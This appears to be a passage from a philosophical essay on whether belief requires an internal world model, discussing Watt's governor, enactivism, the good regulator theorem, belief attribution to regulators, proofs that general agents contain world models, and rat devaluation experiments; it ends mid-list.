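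Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, describes van Gelder's comparison of Watt's governor with one that works by computation. The computational governor would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate an adjustment, make it and start again. Its parts would pass each other representations of speed and pressure. Watt's governor has no separate steps. Its arms and the engine continuously affect each other, which van Gelder calls coupling. Wheeler adds that the governor is not a lookup table either, because a lookup table has to read an input, find the entry and act. Van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, claims more generally that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", meaning roughly that the mathematics of continuous change suits them better than the theory of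 computation.

The obvious reply is that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, but van Gelder pointed out that the two correspond only when the speed is steady. If the arms have length l and the spindle turns at a steady Ω radians a second, then ignoring the weight of the arms and the pull of the linkage, their angle θ from the vertical satisfies cos θ = g/(lΩ²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms 30 centimetres long will hang at about 48 degrees when the spindle turns 67 times a minute, and at about 59 degrees when it turns 76 times. If the engine suddenly goes from 67 turns a minute to 76, the arms take time to rise, which is when the governor is most needed.

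Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers that a representation can be late or wrong. While the arms are still near 48 degrees, they misrepresent the speed, so the valve is open too wide. On Bechtel's account, one thing represents another if some part of the system uses it as a stand-in for the other. The valve cannot respond directly to the speed of the flywheel, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the valve could use. Anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would start with this. Van Gelder also argued that the relation is too complex to be representation, because the engine and the arms each determine what the other does. Bechtel replies that a thing can stand in for something that it also affects.

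Tonneau seems right that van Gelder and Bechtel disagree about whether the governor has representations because they have different notions of representation. If covariation is enough when another part of the system uses it, Bechtel is right, but then thermostats and bacteria have representations too. (A theorem about control even allows us to interpret every regulator as having beliefs.) If a representation has to be usable offline, van Gelder is right, because once the spindle is disconnected from the engine, the arms soon drop and nothing in the governor retains the engine's earlier speed.

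### Minds without content

Enactivists hold that the mind consists in what a living creature does in its surroundings, rather than in a picture of the world inside its head. Some are moderate, such as Noë, who denies in *Precis of Action in Perception* (2006) that seeing consists in building an inner representation, but thinks the brain very likely contains representations. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin are more radical, arguing in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that basic minds have no content, meaning that nothing in them presents the world as being a way it might not be.

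Hutto and Myin accept that covariation by itself cannot be true or false, but they deny that appealing to function, as Dretske does, solves the problem. They argue that natural selection can explain why frogs respond to flies, but not why a frog's inner state should have one truth condition rather than another. A frog can aim at a fly and miss without anything in it being false. On their view, content appears only when people have language and shared practices in which they can correct each other.

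Unlike Davidson, whose view sounds similar, Hutto and Myin think that animals without language have minds and act intelligently. They deny only that these animals' minds and actions involve content.

Hutto and Myin's view fits the bacterium well, but the honeybee is a harder case. If a bee's stored direction for some food were wrong by 20 degrees, the bee would fly the wrong way, and so would the bees that followed its dance. A single error would explain both failures. Hutto and Myin could reply that the bee's past has changed it in a way that affects both its flight and its dance, and that we need not add that anything in it is false. But to predict where all these bees will go, it helps to know where the stored direction places the food and to compare this with where the food is. This is close to Burge's test for representation, which the bee is much more likely to pass than the bacterium.

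### What belief may still require

The bacterium and the governor show that a good deal of control is possible without a world model, but neither is a clear case of a believer, so they do not settle whether belief is possible without one. Burge did not say that his primitive agents had beliefs, and Hutto and Myin think that beliefs with content need more than a model.

Butterfill points out that even those who explain a person's reasons by function accept that she has beliefs, or similar states that carry information. Without such states, it would be a miracle that information could still help her after its source had gone. The bacterium's receptors are always in contact with the nutrient, and the governor's arms are always connected to the engine, but the woman on her way to the fridge has no such contact with the milk. Bechtel mentions the argument that long-range planning requires more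 sophisticated representations than the governor's, because the things that matter to a plan are often absent.

The practical terms also differ in what they require of an agent. Hurley says that an agent acts intentionally only if it can separate means from ends, so that it can try another way of getting what it wants when one fails. A rat can do this when its usual route is blocked. A bacterium can only tumble more or less often, so it may act without acting intentionally.

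It is harder still to call a bacterium irrational. When it swims towards a chemical it cannot digest, it does badly, but, unlike the woman who goes to the fridge instead of the shop despite having seen the empty carton, it has not ignored any information that should have led it to act differently.

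## Whether every system can be credited with beliefs

A bacterium, a steam governor and a thermostat all keep something within limits. Some scientists have argued that anything that regulates well must have a model of what it regulates, and recent work extends the argument from models to beliefs. Taken literally, the extended argument would imply that even a doorstop has beliefs, in which case saying that a person has beliefs would tell us nothing about that person.

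### The good regulator theorem

People who design controls for airport traffic often begin by modelling the traffic, and many scientists have suggested that the brain models its surroundings. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that a model is necessary in both cases.

Conant and Ashby consider an event S in the system, a response R by the regulator and an outcome Z, which depends on both. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, S includes the bird's flight, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure variation by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

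"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds in the same way to the same event in the system. Its response R is therefore a function of the event S, written R = h(S). The paper calls the regulator a model of the system only in this sense.

To prove this, suppose that on mild mornings a heating controller sometimes chooses "low" and sometimes "high", and that the two settings produce different room temperatures. It could make the temperature less variable overall by more often choosing the setting that produces the more common of the two temperatures, so it is not among the most successful controllers. Any settings that a most successful controller alternates between on mild mornings must therefore produce the same temperature, and it can drop all but one without becoming less successful. Doing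 this for every kind of weather leaves one setting for each.

This doesn't cover every good regulator. If "low" and "high" have the same effect on mild mornings, a controller that picks between them at random is just as successful, but its response is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators are not models and call them "unnecessarily complex". Thobani replies in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a partly random regulator may be easier to build than one without randomness.

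Low entropy doesn't make a regulator good in the ordinary sense, since a thermostat that always kept the room freezing would score perfectly. In the discussion of Wentworth's *fixing the good regulator theorem* (2021), a post on LessWrong, one reader imagines a regulator that could clear rubbish from a city's streets, but with mixed results. It does nothing instead, because streets that are reliably full of rubbish have lower entropy. Others fairly defend the word "good" by replying that Conant and Ashby meant only that a good regulator keeps things regular, and that one can choose Z so that low entropy coincides with the outcome one wants.

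Conant and Ashby's use of "model" is harder to defend, because the function h may give the same response to everything. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest successful regulator keeps the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees. That angle is a function of the hole's position only in the trivial sense that it is constant, so it doesn't covary with the position. Wentworth, quoted in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, says that Conant and Ashby's "may be the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper.

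### A spring and a rock

Control theorists later proved stricter results, known together as the internal model principle. In the version Thobani discusses, a regulator has a model of the source of a disturbance if each state of the source goes with a different state of the regulator, and the regulator's present state determines its next one. The putter fails the first condition because its angle is the same wherever the hole is.

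Thobani argues that this is still too easy to satisfy. If a bicycle has a suspension spring over its front wheel, the height of the ground determines the length of the spring, so each height has its own length. If the ground changes in a regular way, the spring's length does too. But the spring is just reacting to the ground, and nothing in the bicycle uses the spring's length to predict the ground ahead.

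One could also require the regulator to keep following the disturbance after losing contact with it. Thobani's other example meets even that requirement. Waves hit a beach at regular intervals, alternately high and low. The first wave throws a rock up the beach if the wave is high, or drags it to the seabed if the wave is low, and the rock then stays there. The rock also contains a kind of clock, because it gives off radiation in a reliable sequence.

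If we number the waves from zero, the even-numbered waves are high when the rock is on the beach, and the odd-numbered waves are high when it is on the seabed. We can put "beach at an even time" and "seabed at an odd time" in one group of states, and the remaining states in another. The rock will then be in the first group whenever the wave is high and in the second whenever it is low, although no wave has touched it since the start. Still, few people would say that the rock has a model of the waves.

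### Beliefs from a set the system never leaves

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, ask whether an observer could treat a regulator's states as beliefs that change sensibly in response to evidence. They do not require the regulator to resemble what it regulates. They conclude that an observer can treat every good regulator this way, at least when time moves in steps and nothing happens at random.

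A simple heater in a room with four temperature levels, from 1 to 4, shows how this works. At each step the temperature rises one level if the heater is on and falls one level if it is off, but never goes below 1 or above 4. The heater then reads the new level, and is on for the next step if the reading is 1 or 2 and off if it is 3 or 4.

The observer first chooses what Virgo and colleagues call a good set, which contains the combinations of heater state and room temperature that count as success. If the householder wants level 2 or 3, the good set is {(on,2), (on,3), (off,2), (off,3)}. The system can start in this set and still leave it. If the heater starts on at level 3, for example, the room goes to level 4. But (on,2) leads to (off,3), which leads back to (on,2), so a system that starts in either of these states stays in the good set.

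The combinations (on,2) and (off,3) therefore form a regulating set, which is a non-empty subset of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if it has a regulating set.

To find the heater's beliefs, the observer lists the temperatures paired with each of the heater's states in the regulating set. Here "on" is paired only with 2, so when the heater is on, it believes the room is at level 2. When it is off, it believes the room is at level 3. In symbols, the belief at agent state x is ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}, where R is the regulating set and y is a state of the surroundings.

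Virgo and colleagues call ψ a consistent belief map if these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. A reasoner who knows that the room is at level 2 and the heater is on will expect level 3. The heater reads 3 and switches off, and ψ maps its "off" state to the belief that the room is at level 3.

Now suppose the householder finds all four levels acceptable. The observer can keep the same regulating set or choose a larger one, {(on,1), (on,2), (off,3), (off,4)}. With the larger set, the heater believes "1 or 2" when it is on and "3 or 4" when it is off. If it is on and then reads 2, a careful reasoner would conclude that the level is exactly 2. The heater stays on, so it still believes only "1 or 2". Virgo and colleagues allow a believer to lose information in this way, as long as it doesn't rule out anything that the evidence leaves open.

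The general proof follows the same steps:

1. An agent in state x believes that its surroundings are in one of the states that go with x in the regulating set.
2. Take any one of those states, y. The agent acts, the surroundings change to y′ and produce a reading, and the agent moves to a new state, x′.
3. The system never leaves the regulating set, so (x′, y′) is also in it.
4. So y′ is one of the states that the agent, now in x′, believes possible.

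The new belief therefore includes every possibility that the old belief, the action and the reading leave open, as consistency requires. Conversely, any consistent belief map gives a set that the system never leaves. The good set provides desires in the same way. In state x, the agent wants its surroundings to be in one of the states that the good set pairs with x. Because the regulating set lies inside the good set, the agent always believes that it has what it wants.

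Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one has no exception for needlessly complicated regulators. It also applies to an organism that regulates its own body temperature, and the beliefs credited to the organism are still about its surroundings.

But the beliefs depend on the observer's choices. Suppose the heater is on at level 2 when someone opens a window, and the room falls to level 1. The heater reads 1 and stays on. It now falsely believes that the room is at level 2 if the observer chose the small regulating set, but correctly believes "1 or 2" if the observer chose the larger one. So whether the heater has made a mistake depends on the observer's choice, and nothing in the heater makes either choice better. Consistency does not require any particular new belief either, because the definition allows any belief after a reading that the old one ruled out.

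Virgo and colleagues accept this dependence. Following Dennett, they say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, but that the patterns that make such an interpretation possible are real.

### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop that keeps a door open is also a good regulator, if we want the door open. It has only one state, which is paired with everything in the regulating set. So the doorstop always believes, correctly, that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. Nothing that happens to the door changes this belief, however detailed the observer's description of the door is.

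Virgo and colleagues compare this with a detective who looks for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. The beliefs their method attributes to her should change with each discovery and so reflect what she knows about the case. They call her "intertwined" with her surroundings, because what she finds out affects what she does next, which affects what she finds out. They do not yet have a way to measure how intertwined a system is, but they expect many simple robots and animals to fall between the doorstop and the detective.

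The heater also falls between them, but much closer to the doorstop. Its belief only switches between two possibilities, and it keeps nothing from earlier readings. The theorem explains why Conant and Ashby's claim seemed to fail for simple devices like the putter. Such devices do have models in this sense, but the models may contain almost nothing.

### Fitting goals and beliefs to any behaviour

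An observer who cannot see inside a system can still try to infer its beliefs and goals from what it does. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system only by its policy, which may involve chance. They imagine an environment for the system and a success signal that the system cannot see. The system's goal is to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once. If no other policy would do better in that environment, the observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and is trying to succeed.

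Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. McGregor and colleagues define a "doom" environment, in which success is impossible. All policies do equally well there, so every policy is optimal. An observer can therefore describe the heater, the doorstop or the woman as acting optimally in a world where nothing they do can help.

Every policy does equally well in the doom environment, so that environment can't be used to predict what a system will do. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask when a system's policy is the single best one for some environment, so that someone who knew the system's beliefs and goal could work out exactly how it would behave. They prove that such an environment exists for every deterministic system, meaning one whose behavior is never random, and for no others.

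The first half of the proof uses a "testing" environment built around the system's own policy. Each step has a three-in-four chance of success, but the first departure from the policy turns the world into the doom environment, where success is impossible. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, while one that departs from it at the first step has only that step's three-in-four chance. So the heater can count as believing that it will lose any chance of success unless it switches on after 1 or 2 and off after 3 or 4. This belief predicts the heater's behaviour perfectly, though it has nothing to do with warmth.

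The second half concerns systems that use chance. Suppose a device tosses a coin to decide whether to come on. Its chance of success is the average of the chances of two other devices, one that comes on and one that doesn't. At least one of these must do at least as well as the coin-tosser, so tossing a coin cannot be the only best policy.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls the combined result a kind of "no-go theorem". We cannot recognise agents just by checking whether their behaviour is the best policy for some goal. This is a problem for the view that a system has beliefs whenever its behaviour fits some set of beliefs and goals.

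The same paper shows that different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behavior. Suppose only one success counts, and a system doesn't know whether it has already succeeded. There is a 90% chance that it has and is now in situation X, where action A would bring another success. There is a 10% chance that it hasn't and is in situation Y, where only action B would bring success. The best choice is B, because a second success would add nothing. An observer might say that the system is certain it is in Y, or that it thinks X much more likely but doesn't care what happens there. Both accounts fit everything it does, just as the woman's walk to the fridge fitted a desire for milk or a desire for beer.

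The rule about chance has an exception when memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway whose exits all look the same. He needs the second exit but cannot remember whether he has passed any. He will never succeed if he always continues or always turns off. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his chance of success is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p = 1/2. Among drivers without memory, therefore, only one who in effect tosses a fair coin at each exit does best. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot yet distinguish good attributions from bad ones, and suspect that limits like the driver's may help.

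### Telling good readings from trivial ones

Dennett excluded trivial cases such as the lectern by asking what new predictions the intentional stance gives us. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, contrast this with tests of consistency like the one for the heater. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters.) They assume that we already know how the system works, and ask whether its states could be the changing beliefs of a rational agent.

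A clear advantage of requiring consistency is that it allows for error, since an agent can reason perfectly from a wrong picture of the world and end up with consistent but false beliefs. But consistency alone cannot rule out the doorstop as a believer, because the belief credited to it never changes and so can't be revised in the wrong way.

A test of predictive gain excludes the doorstop, because its supposed belief helps nobody predict anything new. It also excludes the doom environment, which is compatible with any behaviour. The testing environment is harder to exclude because it predicts everything the system does, but the observer must already know the whole policy to state the belief.

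Simplicity helps here. To state the belief that goes with the testing environment, we have to describe the system's behaviour in full and then add that any departure from it would be a disaster, so the attribution is longer than a description of the behaviour alone. Simplicity would not be enough by itself, because the belief that nothing will help is very short. A good attribution has to be short and also predict a great deal, which is close to Dennett's own account of real patterns.

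The heater fails this combined test because the rule "on after 1 or 2, off after 3 or 4" is as short as any account of what the heater believes and wants. Bennett excluded the thermostat for much the same reason. The woman passes. Her belief about the milk helps predict whether she will go to the fridge, send her son to it or leave milk off the shopping list, and no comparably short rule links all of these to what she has seen and heard.

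One could instead ask how much the attributed beliefs vary with the system's inner states. Along these lines, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, call a model trivial if it and the rest of the system change independently, so that we learn nothing about the rest from the model's state.

The doorstop has at most a trivial model, since it has only one state. For the heater, the answer depends on the regulating set. With {(on,2), (off,3)}, learning that the heater is on reduces the possible temperatures from two to one. With the set of four combinations, it reduces them from four to two. But if any temperature is acceptable, all eight combinations of heater state and temperature also form a regulating set, and learning the heater is on rules out no temperatures. A fair test would have to look for the most informative set available.

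Even then, requiring a system's states to vary with the world admits too many systems. The length of the bicycle spring varies with the ground, and the rock's grouped states vary perfectly with the waves. Thobani argues that nobody could use the rock to predict the waves without an endless list of which clock readings belong in which group. That seems wrong for waves as regular as these, because anyone who could read the clock would only need to know whether the number was odd or even. Thobani's better objection is that the rock does nothing with the correspondence, so the correspondence doesn't explain any success the rock has.

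Thobani therefore proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that the agent can use to guide what it does. This excludes the rock, the spring and Block's lookup table, which never predicts anything. The other tests do not exclude the table, because treating it as a sensible speaker is a far shorter way to predict its replies than listing them, and its position on the tape varies with the conversation.

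An interpretationist need not accept Thobani's condition as a requirement for belief. She can say that the word "belief" still distinguishes some systems from others, because very few systems have a short set of beliefs and desires that predicts a wide range of behaviour. A representationalist will want the condition, but then cannot cite the good regulator theorem or its successors as proof that agents need models, since the models in those theorems need not predict anything. Proofs about agents that can pursue many goals use a stricter idea of a model.

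## Whether a capable agent must contain a model of the world

Brooks's robots found their way around offices by repeatedly sensing their surroundings instead of remembering them. That may be enough for a robot that only collects cans, but one that could do any errand in the building would seem to need to predict the results of its actions. If every versatile agent must have a world model, the dispute about whether belief requires one matters less, because the requirement would exclude narrow agents such as thermostats and bacteria but nothing as versatile as a person.

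*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that versatile agents have a world model. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of P(s′|s, a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action. This is a much stricter sense of "model" than Conant and Ashby's.

### The agents in the proof

The proof concerns a world with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions, and their effects have fixed probabilities. It can eventually get from any state to any other.

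Imagine a delivery robot in a building where the door between the hall and the kitchen sticks. When the robot pushes the door, it gets through seven times in ten on average and otherwise stays in the hall, but nobody has told it this figure.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action immediately, on the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of n such sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and n is the goal's depth. Goals can also offer alternatives, so a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.

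In the proof, an agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The agent must meet this standard on every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent learned or what is inside it.

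### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose someone gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- It beeps, then tries the door ten times and gets through at most k times.
- It flashes a light, then tries the door ten times and gets through more than k times.

After each success, the robot has to return to the hall and try again. The work is the same either way, so the robot should choose whichever result is more likely. Its first action shows which result it chose, and the questioner can then ask again with a different k.

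When k is 6, the robot has about a 65% chance of getting through more than six times, so the best policy is to flash. When k is 7, it has about a 62% chance of getting through at most seven times, so the best policy is to beep. Because the best policy switches at 7 out of 10, the questioner estimates the robot's chance of getting through the door at 0.7. More attempts would give a finer estimate.

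A less reliable robot gives a rougher estimate. With a δ of 0.5, it may choose the less likely result as long as that result is at least half as likely as the other. So it may choose either result when k is 6 or 7. But when k is 5 or 8, one result has a chance of about 85% and the other about 15%, so it must choose the more likely one. It therefore switches at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8.

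By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the questioner recovers a model of the whole world. If P is a true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event that happens half the time, the largest possible errors are as follows:

| Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
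| 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 1001 | 0.07 |

Each attempt at the door takes two sub-goals and the opening signal takes one, so a depth of 11 allows five attempts. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as the best policy, but its choices still reveal an accurate model if it meets this standard on very long goals.

The bound guarantees little about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the bound at a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1 allows an error of up to about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent could act as if the event never happened.

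### Goals for the next step only

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If all the robot's goals are like "be in the kitchen on the next step", it has to choose the action most likely to get it there, but its choice need not depend on how likely that action is to succeed.

To prove that such choices reveal no probabilities, Richens and colleagues consider worlds in which every action has the same effects. Any choices the robot makes in such a world are optimal, whether it ends up in the kitchen always, never or half the time. Someone who knows only that the robot's choices are optimal therefore cannot rule out any value for any single probability.

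### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state could lead to at most five states. The agents learned by acting at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, and ten agents were trained for each amount of experience.

With the longest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those with 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any agent. The method still worked, because the more experienced agents did well on average.

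But these agents were designed to estimate the probabilities from experience and plan with them, although the recovery method used only the agents' choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a model in an agent designed to have one, but not that an agent designed without a model also contains one. For agents with 500 steps of experience, making the goals sixty times longer reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. Most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models.

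### Are the goals too convenient?

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the goals in the proof are unnatural. For example, nobody wants a robot to get through a door at most seven times in ten. The more serious worry is that asking an agent to choose between such goals is close to asking it for the probability, so it is not surprising that good choices reveal that probability.

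Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small set of goals and that other sets would probably work too. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found a simpler set, in which the agent must either succeed or fail several times in a row. Suppose a perfect agent would rather try for one success than for four failures in a row, but would rather try for three failures in a row than for one success. If P is the chance of success, then P is at least (1 − P)⁴ and at most (1 − P)³, so it is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

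These goals are less contrived, but they are still bets on how often something happens. The theorem would not apply to a robot that was good at every errand people want done but bad at such bets.

Harwood and colleagues look instead at an agent that maximises a single reward. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ possible policies, each assigning one action to every state. Each policy is best in an equal share of all possible worlds. Someone who initially knows nothing about the world and learns which policy is best therefore gains n log₂ m bits of information, where one bit halves the possibilities. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model of such a world consists of 1,900 independent probabilities.

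So even a narrow agent's policy contains some information about its world, though not much. Writing down which of the five actions the agent takes in each of the 20 states takes the same 46 bits. The result also holds for an agent that maximises only its next reward, provided it might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about immediate goals, because learning which action is best in each state doesn't determine the probability of any particular outcome.

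### Chance and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees what state it is in. Cifuentes extends it to agents that may choose at random and may not always see what state they are in. For agents that choose at random, the result holds only if the failure rate is below one half. Otherwise the robot could toss a coin to decide whether to beep or flash, and it would always do at least half as well as the best policy without revealing anything about the door.

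Cifuentes calls the extension to hidden states "somewhat counterintuitive", because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. A robot that wandered at random would eventually try the hall door ten times, even if it never knew where it was. It only has to get its first choice right. As Cifuentes notes, it could achieve its goal without realising it. The result fails if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, and it might also fail if the agent had a deadline.

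Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) uses bets about future observations instead. If two histories call for different bets, the memory of an agent that bets well must be in different states after them. For example, a woman who has seen an empty milk carton must differ in some way from one who has seen a full carton if they are to bet differently on what is in the fridge. These bets do not in general reveal the probabilities of hidden events, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations.

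Nayebi also requires only that the agent do well on average. Suppose one bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its chance of winning is 0.75 − 0.5w, which is lower than the best possible chance by a fraction 2w/3. An agent that falls 10% short of the best chance therefore makes the worse bet 15% of the time. The closer the two bets' chances are, the less a wrong bet reduces the agent's chance of winning, and the less we can infer from its performance. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this sort can require an agent to register a difference that its goals never test.

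### When the world changes

An agent may achieve many goals in a stable world but fail when something changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already studied agents that cope with change. They describe the world as a network of variables that cause one another. Someone may intervene by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, or choosing at random among several such changes. The agent is told what the intervention was and makes one decision without any new practice.

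Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such intervention, its decisions almost always reveal the whole network of causes behind the outcome it cares about. As before, the questioner looks for the point where the agent's decision switches, this time by mixing two interventions in varying proportions. If the agent is slightly less than optimal, the errors in the recovered network grow in proportion to its shortfall, and weak causes may be missing.

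Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge how urgent each case is without experimenting on the patients, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce their symptoms. The theorem does not cover agents, such as robots, whose actions affect the outcome by changing the world, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such agents.

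Richens and colleagues point out that coping with such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals in an unchanging world. In an undisturbed house, for example, a thermostat's reading and the room's temperature rise and fall together, so an agent can do well without any information about which causes which. Holding a candle near the thermostat changes the reading but not the room's temperature. An agent that copes with this must treat the reading as an effect of the temperature.

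An agent's behaviour in a single setting may not show which model of the world it has, even if we assume it has one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Two models of the disease both predict, correctly, that the first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. They also agree about how often each result occurs with high or low blood pressure. Suppose new patients are taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. One model predicts that the first and second treatments will work for 20% and 80% of them respectively, while the other predicts 80% and 40%. An observer who has watched the AI treat only the earlier patients cannot tell which treatment it will now choose.

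### Containing a model and using one

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), the published conference version of the proof, has a stronger title than the version that uses "contain". "Need" suggests that the agent depends on the model to decide what to do. "Contain" fits the result better, because Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

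They also write that a capable agent must have "learned" its model, but the proof does not show this. The recovery method takes a finished policy and does not depend on where the policy came from. It would recover a model just as well from a policy that met the bound by chance.

A lookup table could meet the bound too. The world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. For ten attempts at each combination and ten values of k, the table would have to store 20,000 first choices, plus at most 400 entries giving the best action for getting from each state to any other. A phone could easily hold this table, whereas nobody could build Block's table of conversations. But it would cover only the goals used in the proof. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no table could cover all long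 goals.

The small table would contain a model in the theorem's sense, because the questioner could recover every probability from its choices. But the table would never use these probabilities, although whoever filled it in presumably did.

Suppose an engineer tampers with each device. One robot stores the figure 0.7 for the sticking door and uses it whenever it plans. If the engineer changes the figure to 0.2, the robot will switch from flashing to beeping at a lower k, and it may also start taking another route to the kitchen and leave earlier for its deliveries. The table has no single entry for the door, and changing one of its entries changes only one choice.

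Researchers can do something similar with neural networks. Richens and Everitt describe work on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers altered the internal activity that corresponded to the board position, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered position. This is evidence that the network used its representation of the board. Its predictions alone could not have provided this evidence.

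Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circularity, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to changes in its model comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. The objection would be fair against someone who merely assumed such a response, but the Othello researchers made the changes and observed the resulting predictions, which might not have changed accordingly.

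The theorem also allows for agents that choose without a model. If a model-free agent stored separate values for each goal and met the bound, an observer could recover a world model from its choices, even though the agent chose by comparing stored values rather than predicting outcomes.

### What follows for belief

If a world model is just something an observer could recover from an agent's choices, then requiring one for belief excludes few versatile agents, at least among those good at the proof's bets. But this requirement also admits the lookup table. Representationalists who want to exclude the table have to require that the agent use its model, and the theorem does not show that versatile agents use theirs.

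They can add that no real agent could store a separate response for every long goal, so one that handled a great many of them would have to reuse the same information. This is a good reason to expect real agents to use models, but like the argument about the animal with 400 reflexes, it does not apply to agents with unlimited storage.

The theorem also does not show that people have world models. It applies only to agents that do well at long series of bets, such as those about sticking doors, and most people would do badly at them. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a good model may still fail this condition because it plans badly.

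Interpretationists have more use for the recovery method, because it works from behaviour alone. We can predict many of the robot's choices simply by crediting it with the belief that the door opens seven times in ten. Dennett could say the same about the table, and it would not matter to him that 0.7 is not written anywhere inside it. The medical AI is a harder case for interpretationists, because two models fitted everything it had done so far. They can reply that its beliefs also depend on how it would treat the new patients, even if nobody has yet seen it treat any.

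Everyone still faces the problem that the theorem concerns only accurate models, whereas beliefs can be false. Suppose a caretaker oils the door so that it nearly always opens, but the robot goes on choosing as before. It now does badly at bets about the door, so the bound no longer applies, but this is a case where we would want to say that the robot has a false belief. Richens and colleagues offer a variation that covers such cases. If we assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. However, we can't use this proof to show that the agent has a model, because the proof assumes that it does.

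Davidson would not be persuaded in any case, because the robot could use its estimate in every plan without having any idea that the estimate might be wrong.

Those who start from action can accept the whole proof. A bacterium looking for food does not take on whatever goals someone sets it, and it can get what it needs without meeting the bound. If belief required a world model, the bacterium would not count as a believer, but it could still act.

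## How experiments tell belief from habit in animals and people

An engineer can test whether a robot uses its model by changing a stored number and watching what the robot does next. Psychologists test rats in a similar way, by changing what a rat knows or wants and checking whether it acts differently before it can learn anything new by acting. A rat that predicts the results of its actions should adjust at once, while one that acts from habit should carry on as before.

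In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. The action must depend on a belief that it causes a certain outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. The belief and desire must also combine rationally, as when a woman goes to the fridge because she wants milk and thinks going there will get her some.

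Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour alone does not separate belief from desire. An experimenter therefore has to change one while keeping the other the same.

Habits don't depend on what a person currently wants or expects. In an example from *Instrumental Actions*, a set of teaching notes, someone pours at the sight of an empty glass because pouring has led to a reward before.

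### Spoiling the food

The standard test of desire goes back to Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. It has four stages:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food, either sugar pellets or grain pellets. They also get the other kind free, whatever they do.
2. The experimenters take the lever away and make the rats ill after they eat one of the two foods, until they refuse it. For half the rats this is the food they had worked for, and for the other half it is the free food.
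3. The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.
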